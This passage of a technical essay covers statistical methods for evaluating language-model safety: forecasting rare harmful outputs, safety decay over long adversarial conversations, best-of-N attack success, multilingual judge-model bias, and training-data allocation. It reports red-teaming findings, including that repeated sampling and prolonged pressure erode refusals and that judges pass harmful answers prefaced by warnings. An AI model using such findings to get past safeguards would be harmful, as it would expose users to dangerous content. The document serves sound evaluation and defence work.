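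A model can behave well on average and still fail gravely in rare conversations. Suppose a grave failure happens in 1 of every 100,000 English conversations, and half of these failures fall within the 0.1 per cent of conversations that a program scores as riskiest. The failure rate in that group is 0.5 per cent, so sampling about 600 conversations from it gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Random sampling would need about 300,000 conversations for the same chance.

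Now suppose the developer wants the overall rate, and draws 5,000 conversations from the slice and 5,000 from the rest. The slice should produce about 25 failures, enough to estimate its half of the overall rate fairly well. The rest will produce no failures 97.5 per cent of the time, and the estimate will then be about 0.5 per 100,000, half the true rate. In most of the remaining cases, the rest will produce one failure, which after weighting adds 20 per 100,000 to the estimate. The average over many such tests is correct, but almost any one test gives an estimate that is far too low or far too high.

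The method is therefore excellent for finding failures where the risk score is good, but much weaker for ruling them out where the score is low.

### Forecasting from a small test

A model's responses to the same prompt can vary, and this variation gives information about failures that haven't happened yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A prompt that elicits the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts will usually look safe in a test with one attempt, but measuring the probability can distinguish it from a prompt that does so once in a billion.

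Their method predicts the highest elicitation probability among many prompts from a much smaller number. It has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
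4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in real use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. The line means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1 per cent have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.01 per cent, and the riskiest prompt has 0.1 per cent. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9 as n grows from 100 to 1,000. The forecast multiplies −ln p by the same factor, 0.75, for each further tenfold increase in n.

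| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest prompt | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5.4% |

Only the first two rows come from the test.

Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of about 250-fold. It underestimated the true value 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for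 the line.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a developer with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate with little computation. Measuring how often responses contain any useful instructions requires repeated sampling. A smaller experiment did this with at least 100 responses to each prompt, and the forecasts were right in 75 per cent of cases about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

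Small probabilities also add up. If 500,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does so is over 99 per cent. An attacker can raise the odds in the same way by repeating one request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* fits a distribution to the success probabilities of different requests and uses 100 samples to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts. Its mean absolute error was 1.66, compared with 12.04 for a baseline.

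These forecasts can help decide where to test more, but they can't replace coverage of rare contexts. Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in real use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so a forecast from English prompts may not hold for Yoruba. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. For the rare context in the invented example, the developer should fit the line to prompts from that context and extend it to the 10,000 such prompts expected in a million conversations.

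### Failures that emerge over a long conversation

Some failures are rare in tests mainly because the tests are short. According to Peart and colleagues, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured this for three open-weight models by having a second copy of each model play a user who keeps pursuing a harmful request. The share of safe responses fell from 85 to 100 per cent at the first reply to 38 to 61 per cent at the sixth and 15 to 44 per cent at the fifty-first. They used only two harmful requests and one automated judge, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

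A test of AI agents found a smaller effect. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with a four-turn limit and then a ten-turn limit, and the unsafe rate rose from 43.3 to 49.4 per cent. For failures that involve errors building up over several steps, it rose from 62.9 to 80.0 per cent. Some increase is expected because a longer episode gives the agent more opportunities to fail.

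Both tests put the model under deliberate pressure. Peart and colleagues instead studied conversations in which an ordinary user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking and replying to a friend, and mentions signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse in passing. They worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios, each containing five such signs. In one version of each scenario, the user mentioned all five signs in message 21, and in the other, the user mentioned them one at a time, in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Two of the support workers decided how strong a response each scenario required.

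The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the final reply met their standard and the percentage in which it at least suggested getting support.

| Model | Met the standard: signs together | Met the standard: signs spread out | Suggested support: signs together | Suggested support: signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | 87 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68 | 59 | 100 | 91 |
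| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 3 | 100 | 71 |
| Grok 4.3 | 41 | 3 | 96 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39 | 6 | 100 | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26 | 4 | 94 | 57 |

Spreading the signs out weakened the responses. Conversation length alone can't explain the difference, because both versions have 21 user messages. The support workers almost never thought that spreading the signs out justified a weaker response.

The standard is demanding, and people may reasonably disagree with it, because in eight of the nine scenarios a gentle suggestion to seek help was not enough. But Grok's fall from 96 to 31 per cent on the easier measure is hard to dismiss. The more than 7,400 conversations are repeated runs of nine scenarios built on one English script, so they give little idea of how much the gap would vary with other scripts. The judge was also a Claude model, although its verdicts agreed closely with a researcher's on 80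 replies. Peart and colleagues tested the models without the system prompts and safety classifiers that real products add.

The finding also affects screening. A filter that processes one message at a time would tend to miss the conversations in which most of these models responded worst, because a remark about poor sleep in one message and a skipped meal in another are not alarming on their own. Filters for this context need to process whole conversations, which takes more compute.

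Failures may also occur at different points in a conversation depending on the language. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a multi-turn test of mental health conversations in English and Chinese, found that linguistic and cultural framing changed the form and timing of safety failures. A test that stops at a fixed turn could make one language look safer only because its failures come later.

### Dividing a budget of turns

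If a conversation takes 21 replies to produce one verdict, a developer limited to 10,000 replies can complete only 476 conversations. The developer can stop some conversations early, but then doesn't know whether they would have failed later. Statisticians call such results censored. The estimated failure rate will be too low if the developer counts them all as safe, and too high if it counts them all as failures.

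Random stopping with weights avoids both errors. Suppose a developer wants to know how many of 1,000 test conversations would fail within 20 turns, but can run only 8,000 turns instead of the full 20,000. The developer runs all of them for five turns, and 50 fail. The developer then continues a random 200 of the remaining 950 to turn 20, and 16 of these fail. Each of the 200 represents 4.75 conversations, so the estimated total is 50 + 16 × 4.75 = 126 failures, or 12.6 per cent.

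Choosing at random which conversations to continue ignores what the developer already knows about them. DAPRO, which Feldman and Romano introduced in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026), instead allocates the budget as multi-turn tests proceed. It builds on the method in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025), which predicts a lower bound on how many responses to a prompt the model will produce before an unsafe one. If the bound counted turns instead, a bound of 12 at the 90 per cent level would mean that the first failure comes at turn 12 or later in nine out of ten cases.

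To check such a bound, the tester has to run some conversations as far as turn 12. Davidov and colleagues show that when the bound is high and the stopping points are chosen at random, regardless of the prompt, few runs get far enough, and each one that does gets an enormous weight. Their improved method sets the stopping point according to the prompt.

Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, adapted this line of work to tasks that arrive one after another. They studied how long agents take to succeed, but note that the method could equally measure the time until unsafe behaviour. For each task, they choose a probability π of running it up to the predicted limit and never let π fall below a fixed minimum, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme. They also use a prediction ρ of the probability that the bound is wrong. Each task then contributes

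ρ + (I/π)(y − ρ)

where I is 1 if they ran the task to the limit and 0 if not, and y is 1 if the bound proved wrong. A task they didn't run contributes only its prediction, while a task they did run also corrects for errors in the predictions. The result is right on average even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions make it less noisy.

In tests on software, document retrieval and instruction-following tasks, this produced tighter bounds than a simpler weighted method. However, the guarantee applies only to the average over all tasks, so the bounds could still be wrong for most conversations in a small language.

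### Exposing failures and estimating their rate

A test that is good at finding failures usually gives a misleading failure rate unless the developer corrects for how they chose the cases. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sampling methods on DistilBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The model was wrong on 11 per cent of 50,000 reviews. With 200 tests, a simple random sample found 22 errors on average. A method that concentrated on groups of reviews where the model's confidence varied more found 79, which without correction would imply an error rate of nearly 40 per cent.

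Even with its statistical correction, that method estimated the model's accuracy less precisely than random sampling did. Another method, DeepEST, found 76 errors and produced an estimate nearly as good as the best ones, because it kept track of each review's probability of selection. A developer can therefore find errors and estimate accuracy in the same test, at least when the model reports its confidence and each answer is clearly right or wrong, though safety responses seldom meet both conditions.

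Because sensitive conversations are so rare, OpenAI supplements measurements of real traffic with separate sets of hard test cases. It built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI states that the error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic.

The size of an improvement can also differ between the two kinds of measurement. The table compares an August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the October 2025 update. The reduction in undesired responses on the hard tests is calculated from the compliance rates, while the reduction for real traffic is OpenAI's own estimate.

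| Context | Compliant on hard tests, before | Compliant on hard tests, after | Fall in undesired responses, hard tests | Fall in undesired responses, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

In the two contexts with new tests, the improvement looks larger on the hard cases. Selection may explain part of this. If a developer collects cases that an old model handled badly, some of those failures will have happened by chance, and a new model would do better on them even if it were no safer overall. For suicide and self-harm, where OpenAI already had safety measures, the two figures are close.

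Hard tests are still the right tool for finding what to fix, and a sample of real traffic would take far too long to produce a thousand difficult cases. But a compliance rate of 92 per cent on these tests doesn't mean that 8 per cent of users in distress get a bad answer. The true share could be much lower because the test cases are unusually difficult, or higher in situations they don't include.

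### Contexts that nobody has listed

The allocation rules in the earlier sections all start from a list of strata. Even equal allocation requires knowing how many there are. The rules can't assign prompts to a context that isn't on the list, so the developer has to use judgement to decide how much of the budget to set aside for finding unlisted contexts.

Part of that budget can go to a random sample of the traffic that fits no existing stratum, which gives every kind of conversation some chance of selection. Reviewers can also use the sample to estimate how much remains undiscovered. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the share of this traffic in kinds not yet seen is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. If reviewers sort 10,000 sampled conversations into kinds and 40 kinds appear only once, about 0.4 per cent of the traffic belongs to kinds they haven't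 seen. The figure depends on how finely they sort, and it doesn't indicate whether the unseen conversations are dangerous.

Clustering can make the search more efficient. A program groups conversations with similar content, and reviewers read a few from each group, including the small groups that a random sample would probably miss. This works best for contexts with a distinctive topic. The conversations that Peart and colleagues wrote would probably be grouped with those about recipes and messages to friends, because most of their text is about those topics.

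Exploratory testing depends less on what is already in the traffic. Testers work without a fixed script and follow up anything surprising, and people with relevant experience can suggest situations that a developer wouldn't think of, as the support workers did for Peart and colleagues. The number of failures they find doesn't show how common those failures are. Exploratory testing is useful because it adds contexts to the list, and the developer can then screen traffic for them, estimate their shares and allocate prompts in the usual way. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only in October 2025. It estimated then that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of it, the same share as showed explicit signs of suicidal planning.

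## Translation and grading errors that larger samples do not remove

The sample-size calculations in the earlier sections assume that every response gets the right label and that every prompt tests what its author intended. Both assumptions fail to some extent in every language, more in some than in others, and adding prompts doesn't fix either problem.

### Bias and variance

The average squared error of an estimate has two parts:

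average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the true rate and the average estimate over many repeated tests. Variance measures how far individual estimates scatter around that average. A larger sample reduces only the variance.

Suppose a judge model grades the low-resource stratum of the invented example, where the true failure rate is 10 per cent. The judge flags 80 per cent of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. In 1,000 responses, it flags 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and 45 of the 900 safe ones, so the measured failure rate is 12.5 per cent, an upward bias of 2.5 percentage points.

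The variance is 0.125 × 0.875 / n, which equals the squared bias when n is 175. Beyond 175 prompts, most of the error comes from the judge. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 3.5 points with 175 prompts and 2.6 points with 2,035, the number that Neyman allocation gave this stratum. No number of prompts could bring it below 2.5 points. A sample of 133 responses with correct human labels would give the same typical error as 2,035 with the judge's labels. The developer should therefore spend the next part of the budget on better labels.

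Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. If q_u is the fraction of unsafe responses that the judge catches and q_s is the fraction of safe responses that it clears, then

reported rate = q_u p + (1 − q_s)(1 − p)

The table applies this to all four strata, with the same judge in each.

| Stratum | True failure rate | Reported rate | Flagged responses that are really unsafe |
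|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 5.75% | 14% |
| Other widely used languages | 2% | 6.5% | 25% |
| Low-resource languages | 10% | 12.5% | 64% |
| One rare context | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| All use | 2.3% | 6.7% | 27% |

The measured rate for the rare context is exactly right only because the judge's errors happen to cancel out. In every 100 responses, it misses four unsafe ones and wrongly flags four safe ones. In English, where failures are rare, false alarms make the measured rate almost six times the true rate. The model fails ten times as often in low-resource languages as in English, but the measured rate is only about twice as high.

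If the judge's accuracy differs between languages, even the ranking of languages can be wrong. If the judge flagged 50 per cent of unsafe responses in one language and cleared 98 per cent of safe ones, a true unsafe-response rate of 10 per cent would appear as 6.8 per cent. That language would look about as safe as the other widely used languages, although the model gives unsafe responses in it five times as often.

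### How judge models perform in different languages

In the government institutes' joint exercise, Vij and colleagues compared a judge model's labels with those of human annotators. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9 per cent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 in Telugu, 10.6 in Mandarin, 8.9 in Farsi, 8.3 in French and 6.7 in Korean. In the other four languages, including Kiswahili, they disagreed on no more than 5 per cent. At least in this small set, the amount of text in a language is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge works in it.

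A judge's bias can be smaller than its disagreement rate because errors in opposite directions cancel. The judge in the worked case is wrong about 6.5 per cent of responses, but its bias is 2.5 percentage points. In the joint exercise, however, the most common cause of disagreement made the judge too lenient. It accepted responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway. In one example, a user had a named person's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer as factual, while the human annotator thought it helped the user to do something wrong. On average, annotators found only 15 per cent of one model's answers and 26 per cent of the other's unacceptable, so errors of this kind could hide a large share of the failures in Japanese or Telugu.

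To compare judge models, Neuwinger and colleagues had other models regrade 5,000 responses that their main judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, had already graded. The table shows Cohen's kappa for answers to harmful prompts. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Second judge | English | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
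| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Much of the disagreement was about the threshold for counting an answer as harmful. The main judge and Llama-3.3-70B disagreed on 640 answers, and the main judge was stricter on 611 of them, often because the answer complied only in part. The judges agreed much more closely on whether a model had refused a harmless request (0.90), so a developer can rely on automatic grading more for over-refusal than for harm.

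The choice of judge can also change a conclusion. With the main judge, Apertus-8B's attack success rate on the HarmBench prompts was 4.1 points higher in translation than in English. It was 3.5 points higher with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and 1.6 points lower with Llama Guard, although that last estimate was very noisy. No human graded these answers, so the comparison can't show which judge was right.

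Safety classifiers, smaller models trained to flag harmful text, have similar problems. *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) tested five of them on prompts in 18 languages and found that all five detected harm unevenly. One of the best flagged an English question about burning down an orphanage but passed the same question in Italian, Javanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. The two best classifiers also flagged too many safe prompts, and the gap between their accuracy on safe and unsafe prompts was wider in Swahili, Thai and Hindi. Vajjala ran mostly small models on a laptop, so larger ones may do better.

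Researchers seldom check for such differences. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 computational linguistics papers that mentioned judge models. Only 33 of those papers used the models to evaluate outputs in multilingual or low-resource settings, and most of the 33 relied on a single judge.

Asking the same judge repeatedly and averaging its scores reduces only random error. In *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) query the judge more often about the responses whose scores vary most, which estimates its average score more precisely. If the judge consistently accepts harmful answers that open with a warning, its average score for those answers will still be wrong.

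### What translation does to a prompt

A translation can remove the harm from a request, make the request harder to understand, or make it easier for the model to refuse. Suppose translation errors make one in five harmful prompts harmless. A model that would fail on 10 per cent of the intended prompts will then appear to fail on about 8 per cent, however many prompts the developer translates in the same way. A native speaker who checks 100 random translations can estimate the share of faulty ones to within about 8 percentage points. This is often a better use of the speaker's time than translating 100 more prompts.

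Vij and colleagues found that machine translation into Cantonese kept producing Mandarin wording and simplified characters, which a native speaker had to edit heavily to fix. They also found that leaving English names in translated prompts mixed the languages and made the tests less effective.

The wording of a correct translation can affect how often models comply. Neuwinger and colleagues tested two paraphrases of each prompt in the same language. On the elaborate WildGuardMix requests, all seven models complied with the paraphrases more often than with the main version, by up to 3.7 points. The short HarmBench requests showed no such pattern. A 3-point gap between two languages could therefore come from the translators' phrasing. Using several translations of each elaborate prompt would reduce this risk.

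The labels on the prompts can also be wrong. Safety experts checked a sample for Neuwinger and colleagues and endorsed 91 per cent of the "harmful" labels. Of the "harmless" labels, they endorsed 65 per cent, rejected 19 per cent and were mostly unsure about the rest. If those 19 per cent really were harmful, a perfect model would refuse them and get an over-refusal rate of 19 per cent.

Label quality also seemed to vary by language. Reviewers endorsed 79 of 80 labels in both English and German, but the only Greek reviewer endorsed 22 of 40 and also rated the Greek wording as much less natural. Each language had only one or two reviewers, so these differences may partly reflect personal standards. Ten of the eleven languages were European and the other was Chinese, so the check doesn't cover Yoruba or Hausa, the languages a developer has most reason to check.

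Some errors are already in the English originals. Vajjala found that MultiJail, whose prompts are all supposed to be harmful, includes a question asking who is getting married. Accurate translation carries this error into nine other languages.

### Incoherent answers

When a model writes poorly in a language, some of its answers can't usefully be labeled safe or unsafe. In the joint exercise, a model answered a Telugu question about whether a man was someone's parent by drifting into English and giving an unrelated biography of the actress Reese Witherspoon. The institutes added a "not applicable" label partly for such cases.

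How a developer counts incoherent answers can change the measured attack success rate more than sampling error does. Suppose a model gives 100 unsafe answers, 600 safe ones and 300 incoherent ones to 1,000 harmful requests. The attack success rate is 10 per cent if incoherent answers count as safe, about 14 per cent if the developer excludes them, and 40 per cent if they count as unsafe.

Counting incoherent answers as safe also creates the problem already noted for GPT-4 in Hmong. If a later version answers all 1,000 requests coherently and the same share of its coherent answers is unsafe, its unsafe rate will rise from 10 to 14 per cent. Developers should report the incoherent share separately for each language, so that readers can tell a model that refuses from one that can't write the answer.

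### Correcting the judge with human labels

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can work back from the reported rate to the true one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (reported rate + q_s − 1) / (q_u + q_s − 1)

In the worked case, this is (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75, which gives the true 10 per cent. The developer estimates q_u and q_s from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

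The correction removes the bias but adds variance. With 2,000 responses graded only by the judge and a random calibration set of 200, the standard error is about 2.5 points, compared with 2.1 from the 200 human labels alone. The formula uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, although they also give a direct estimate of the failure rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is also unstable when the judge is weak. If the judge catches half of the unsafe responses in a language and clears 70 per cent of the safe ones, the formula's denominator is 0.2, which multiplies any error in the numerator by five.

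The method may let a developer reuse one calibration set for several models, provided the judge makes the same kinds of error on all of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the method also stays accurate when failures are more common in the calibration set than in the test, as long as q_u and q_s don't change. The evidence above gives no reason to expect q_u and q_s to be the same in English and Telugu, so each language needs its own calibration set.

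Prediction-powered inference usually makes better use of the human labels. It starts with the judge's average and corrects it by the average difference between human and judge labels on a smaller sample. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, do this separately in each stratum:

p̂_h = λ_h × (average of f over judge-only responses) + average of (y − λ_h f) over human-labelled responses

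Here f is the judge's label, y is the human label, and λ_h is the weight given to the judge in stratum h, where zero means ignoring the judge. The best λ_h is close to the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f, and in the worked case it is about 0.6. With 200 human labels and 2,000 judge-only ones, the standard error is 1.6 points, about the same as 345 human labels alone would give.

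### Dividing human and automatic labels among strata

Fisch and colleagues also derive the best way to divide both kinds of label. If n_h is the number of human labels in a stratum and N_h the number of judge-only labels, then

n_h is proportional to W_h × SD(y − λ_h f)

N_h is proportional to W_h × λ_h × SD(f)

where SD is the standard deviation within the stratum. This is Neyman's rule applied twice. Human labels go to large strata where the judge is a poor guide to what people would decide, and judge-only labels go to large strata where the judge's labels vary and carry weight.

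Suppose the developer has 1,000 human labels and plenty of judge labels. If the judge catches 90 per cent of unsafe responses and clears 99 per cent of safe ones in all four strata, low-resource languages should get 140 of the human labels. That number rises to 210 if the judge's rates in those languages are only 80 and 95 per cent, as in the worked case, and to 266 if its labels there are worthless.

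The cost version of Neyman's rule gives the best mix of human-labelled and judge-only responses within a stratum. In the worked case, if a human label costs 100 times as much as a judge label, this mix has eight or nine judge-only responses for each human-labelled one. However, every judge-only response also needs a prompt, so where a person has to translate each prompt, a judge label costs much more than running the judge.

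Fisch and colleagues tested the method on real data, stratifying by the judge's score instead of by language. On a set of multilingual summaries, 300 human ratings gave about the same precision as 600 would have without the judge. They estimated the standard deviations in the allocation rule from the judge's confidence, because the true values were unknown. Their confidence intervals are reliable only for large samples, which is a serious limitation in a language with 50 human labels.

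### When the judge's confidence misleads

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, asked which parts of such a method produce the gain. They took data that people had already labelled in full, hid the labels, revealed only those that a method requested, and compared its estimate with the known answer. The data included three collections of human preferences between responses, along with human judgments of whether the cited evidence supported each answer from 19 question-answering systems.

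Their baseline sorted the responses into ten strata by the judge's score, sampled each stratum in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels, weighting each stratum by its share of the population. On the preference data, sampling without score strata gave a squared error 7 to 62 per cent higher than this baseline. With the strata, the best possible linear correction using the judge's scores reduced the error by only another 1.00 to 5.27 per cent. A similar correction without strata reduced the error by 5 to 38 per cent on the preference data. Stratifying and correcting therefore use much of the same information, so a developer who does one thoroughly gains little from adding the other.

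Unequal allocation had larger effects. Liu, Zou and colleagues used the judge's scores to predict where human labels would vary and assigned more of the human labeling there. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5 per cent reduction to a 71.7 per cent increase.

In the worst case, the judge assigned a near-certain probability that the answers in its highest-scoring stratum were good, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 human labels to 5, but people had rejected 23 per cent of those answers. The rule helped most for a system whose five lowest-scoring strata actually contained no variation. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26 of 27 comparisons. The researchers recommend starting with the proportional baseline and adding complexity only when there is evidence that it helps.

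These were not safety tests, and safety failures are usually much rarer than rejected answers, which probably makes overconfidence more dangerous. In the worked case, the judge clears 1,750 of 2,000 low-resource responses, but 40 of the cleared responses are unsafe. Proportional sampling would give the cleared responses 175 of 200 human labels, and the chance of finding none of the 40 failures would be 2 per cent. If the developer trusted the judge and cut the 175 labels to 35, that chance would rise to about 45 per cent. Developers can divide labels among languages by Neyman's rule or one of the compromises, but within a language where nobody has checked the judge, the responses it clears should keep at least their proportional share of the human labels.

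## Dividing training data: learning curves and oversampling

To divide training examples across strata, a developer needs to know how many failures one more example would prevent in each stratum. Neyman's rule doesn't carry over directly to training data because it assigns more prompts to strata where results vary more, and results can vary a great deal in a stratum that training barely improves.

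### The gain from one more example

A learning curve is the relation between the number of training examples and the failure rate that remains. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed one for a model that serves several groups. If the training set has n examples, n_h of them from stratum h, the failure rate in that stratum is approximately

e_h = a_h / n_h^p + b_h / n^q + F_h

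- The first term falls as the developer adds examples from stratum h itself. The exponent p sets how steeply it falls: with p = ½, four times as many examples halve it.
- The second term falls with the total number of examples, whichever strata they come from. It covers what the strata have in common.
- F_h is a floor, the part of the failure rate that remains however much data the developer adds.

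For a fixed total n, the second and third terms are the same however the developer divides the examples. The task is therefore to minimise Σ W_h a_h / n_h^p with sample sizes that add up to n. A Lagrange multiplier gives the answer, as it did for Neyman's rule:

−p W_h a_h / n_h^(p+1) + λ = 0, and therefore n_h is proportional to (W_h a_h)^(1/(1+p))

At this point, adding one more example to any stratum would prevent the same number of failures. If an example in stratum h costs c_h, then W_h a_h / c_h replaces W_h a_h.

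The rule differs from Neyman's mainly in how it treats population shares. The variance of an overall estimate weights each stratum by W_h², whereas the average failure rate weights it by W_h. So Neyman's rule gives proportional allocation when every stratum has the same spread, but the training rule gives small strata more than their share when every stratum has the same learning curve. With p = ½, the four strata in the invented example, whose population shares are 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent, would get 50.6, 31.9, 14.3 and 3.3 per cent of the examples.

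This means that a developer who cares only about the average failure rate, and has no reason to think the small strata are harder, should still oversample them. An extra example lowers the failure rate more in a stratum that has few examples, and this outweighs the smaller number of users who benefit. Rolf and colleagues prove that when all groups have the same learning curve, the best allocation gives any group no larger than the average group at least its population share.

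### Training on 10,000 examples

Suppose the failure rate in stratum h is a_h/√n_h, with no shared term and no floor, where n_h is the number of training examples in that stratum. The constant a_h is 1 for English and the other widely used languages, and 2 for low-resource languages and the rare context. The table shows n_h for each stratum, with the resulting failure rate in brackets.

| Allocation | English | Other widely used | Low-resource | Rare context | Average failure rate |
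|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6,000 (1.3%) | 3,000 (1.8%) | 900 (6.7%) | 100 (20.0%) | 2.12% |
| Lowest average | 4,584 (1.5%) | 2,887 (1.9%) | 2,054 (4.4%) | 475 (9.2%) | 1.93% |
| Equal | 2,500 (2.0%) | 2,500 (2.0%) | 2,500 (4.0%) | 2,500 (4.0%) | 2.20% |

Under proportional allocation, one more example in the rare context would prevent about ten failures per million conversations. One more in low-resource languages would prevent about three, and one more in English fewer than one. Moving examples until these gains are equal lowers the average failure rate by 9 per cent and more than halves the rate in the rare context, but raises the rate for English users from 1.3 to 1.5 per cent.

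Equal allocation has a slightly higher average failure rate than proportional allocation, but its worst stratum fails only a fifth as often. Minimax allocation, which aims only to lower the worst stratum's failure rate, would reduce it further.

When examples from a stratum cost more, the case for oversampling it is weaker but does not disappear. If low-resource examples cost four times as much as others, and the budget could still buy 10,000 examples at the lower price, the best number of low-resource examples would fall from 2,054 to 727. Their share of spending would still rise from 21 to 29 per cent.

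As with power allocation, the answer depends on how finely the developer divides the strata. If the low-resource stratum again consists of 60 equally used languages, and an example in one does not reduce failures in the others, the rule gives the stratum half of the budget. Each language then gets only about 84 examples and still has a failure rate of 22 per cent. The amount of transfer between languages therefore matters as much as how the developer divides the examples.

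### Experiments with two groups

Rolf and colleagues tested their model on five datasets, each with two groups: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin images from older and younger patients, book reviews in two genres, online students with more and less education, and census records of men and women. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied each group's share from 0% to 100%.

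Average error changed little over a wide range of splits, though the error in each group could change considerably. For the photographs, average error rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10 per cent or more than 80 per cent of the training set. A developer can therefore often improve results for a small group without raising average error much, as long as every group makes up some minimum share of the training data.

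The fitted curves followed the general trends but varied a lot in shape. The exponent p was about 0.5 for both groups of photographs, between 0.13 and 0.20 for the skin images, and between 0.02 and 0.21 for the other three datasets. The two groups in a dataset often had different exponents, but the formula for the best allocation assumes they have the same one. For the book reviews, the total number of examples mattered more than their genre.

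In a further test on the book reviews, Rolf and colleagues fitted the curves to a pilot of 2,500 examples per genre. They then used the curves to choose a split for a new, larger training set, aiming to lower the error of the worse-off genre. On average, their split did this better than a proportional or an equal one, without raising the overall error. But the recommended split depended heavily on which reviews were in the pilot. Over ten pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 4 per cent for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost nothing to 82 per cent for 40,000, so a developer shouldn't rely on a fitted curve for training sets much larger than the pilot.

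More data can also make results worse, which the model does not allow for. The skin images came from several studies, and the largest contributed 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of harmless lesions. Removing those images from training raised the score on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### New examples, repeated examples and weights

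The formula assumes that every example is new. A developer who can't get enough new examples can show the model the existing ones more often or give them more weight in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, but neither adds information. If the rare context has only 100 distinct examples, repeating them until there are 475 could leave its failure rate at 20 per cent instead of lowering it to 9.2 per cent.

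Repeating examples can make the model memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), a speech recognition project, warns of this for very small Chinese dialect datasets when every dialect is equally likely to be sampled. UniMax sampling limits the risk by capping how many times any example may appear, then dividing the rest of the training budget equally among the other languages.

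Heavy repetition can still be worthwhile. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which covers speech in more than 1,600 languages, compared several degrees of oversampling by training a billion-parameter model for 200,000 steps. With no oversampling, the model did by far the worst on low-resource languages. Making all languages equally frequent gave the best results in the comparison by level of resources. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a small language model, tried UniMax and another form of oversampling but rejected both because they made the model worse in high-resource languages. The choices differed because the speech team mainly wanted to support low-resource languages, while the Gamayun team was more concerned with high-resource ones.

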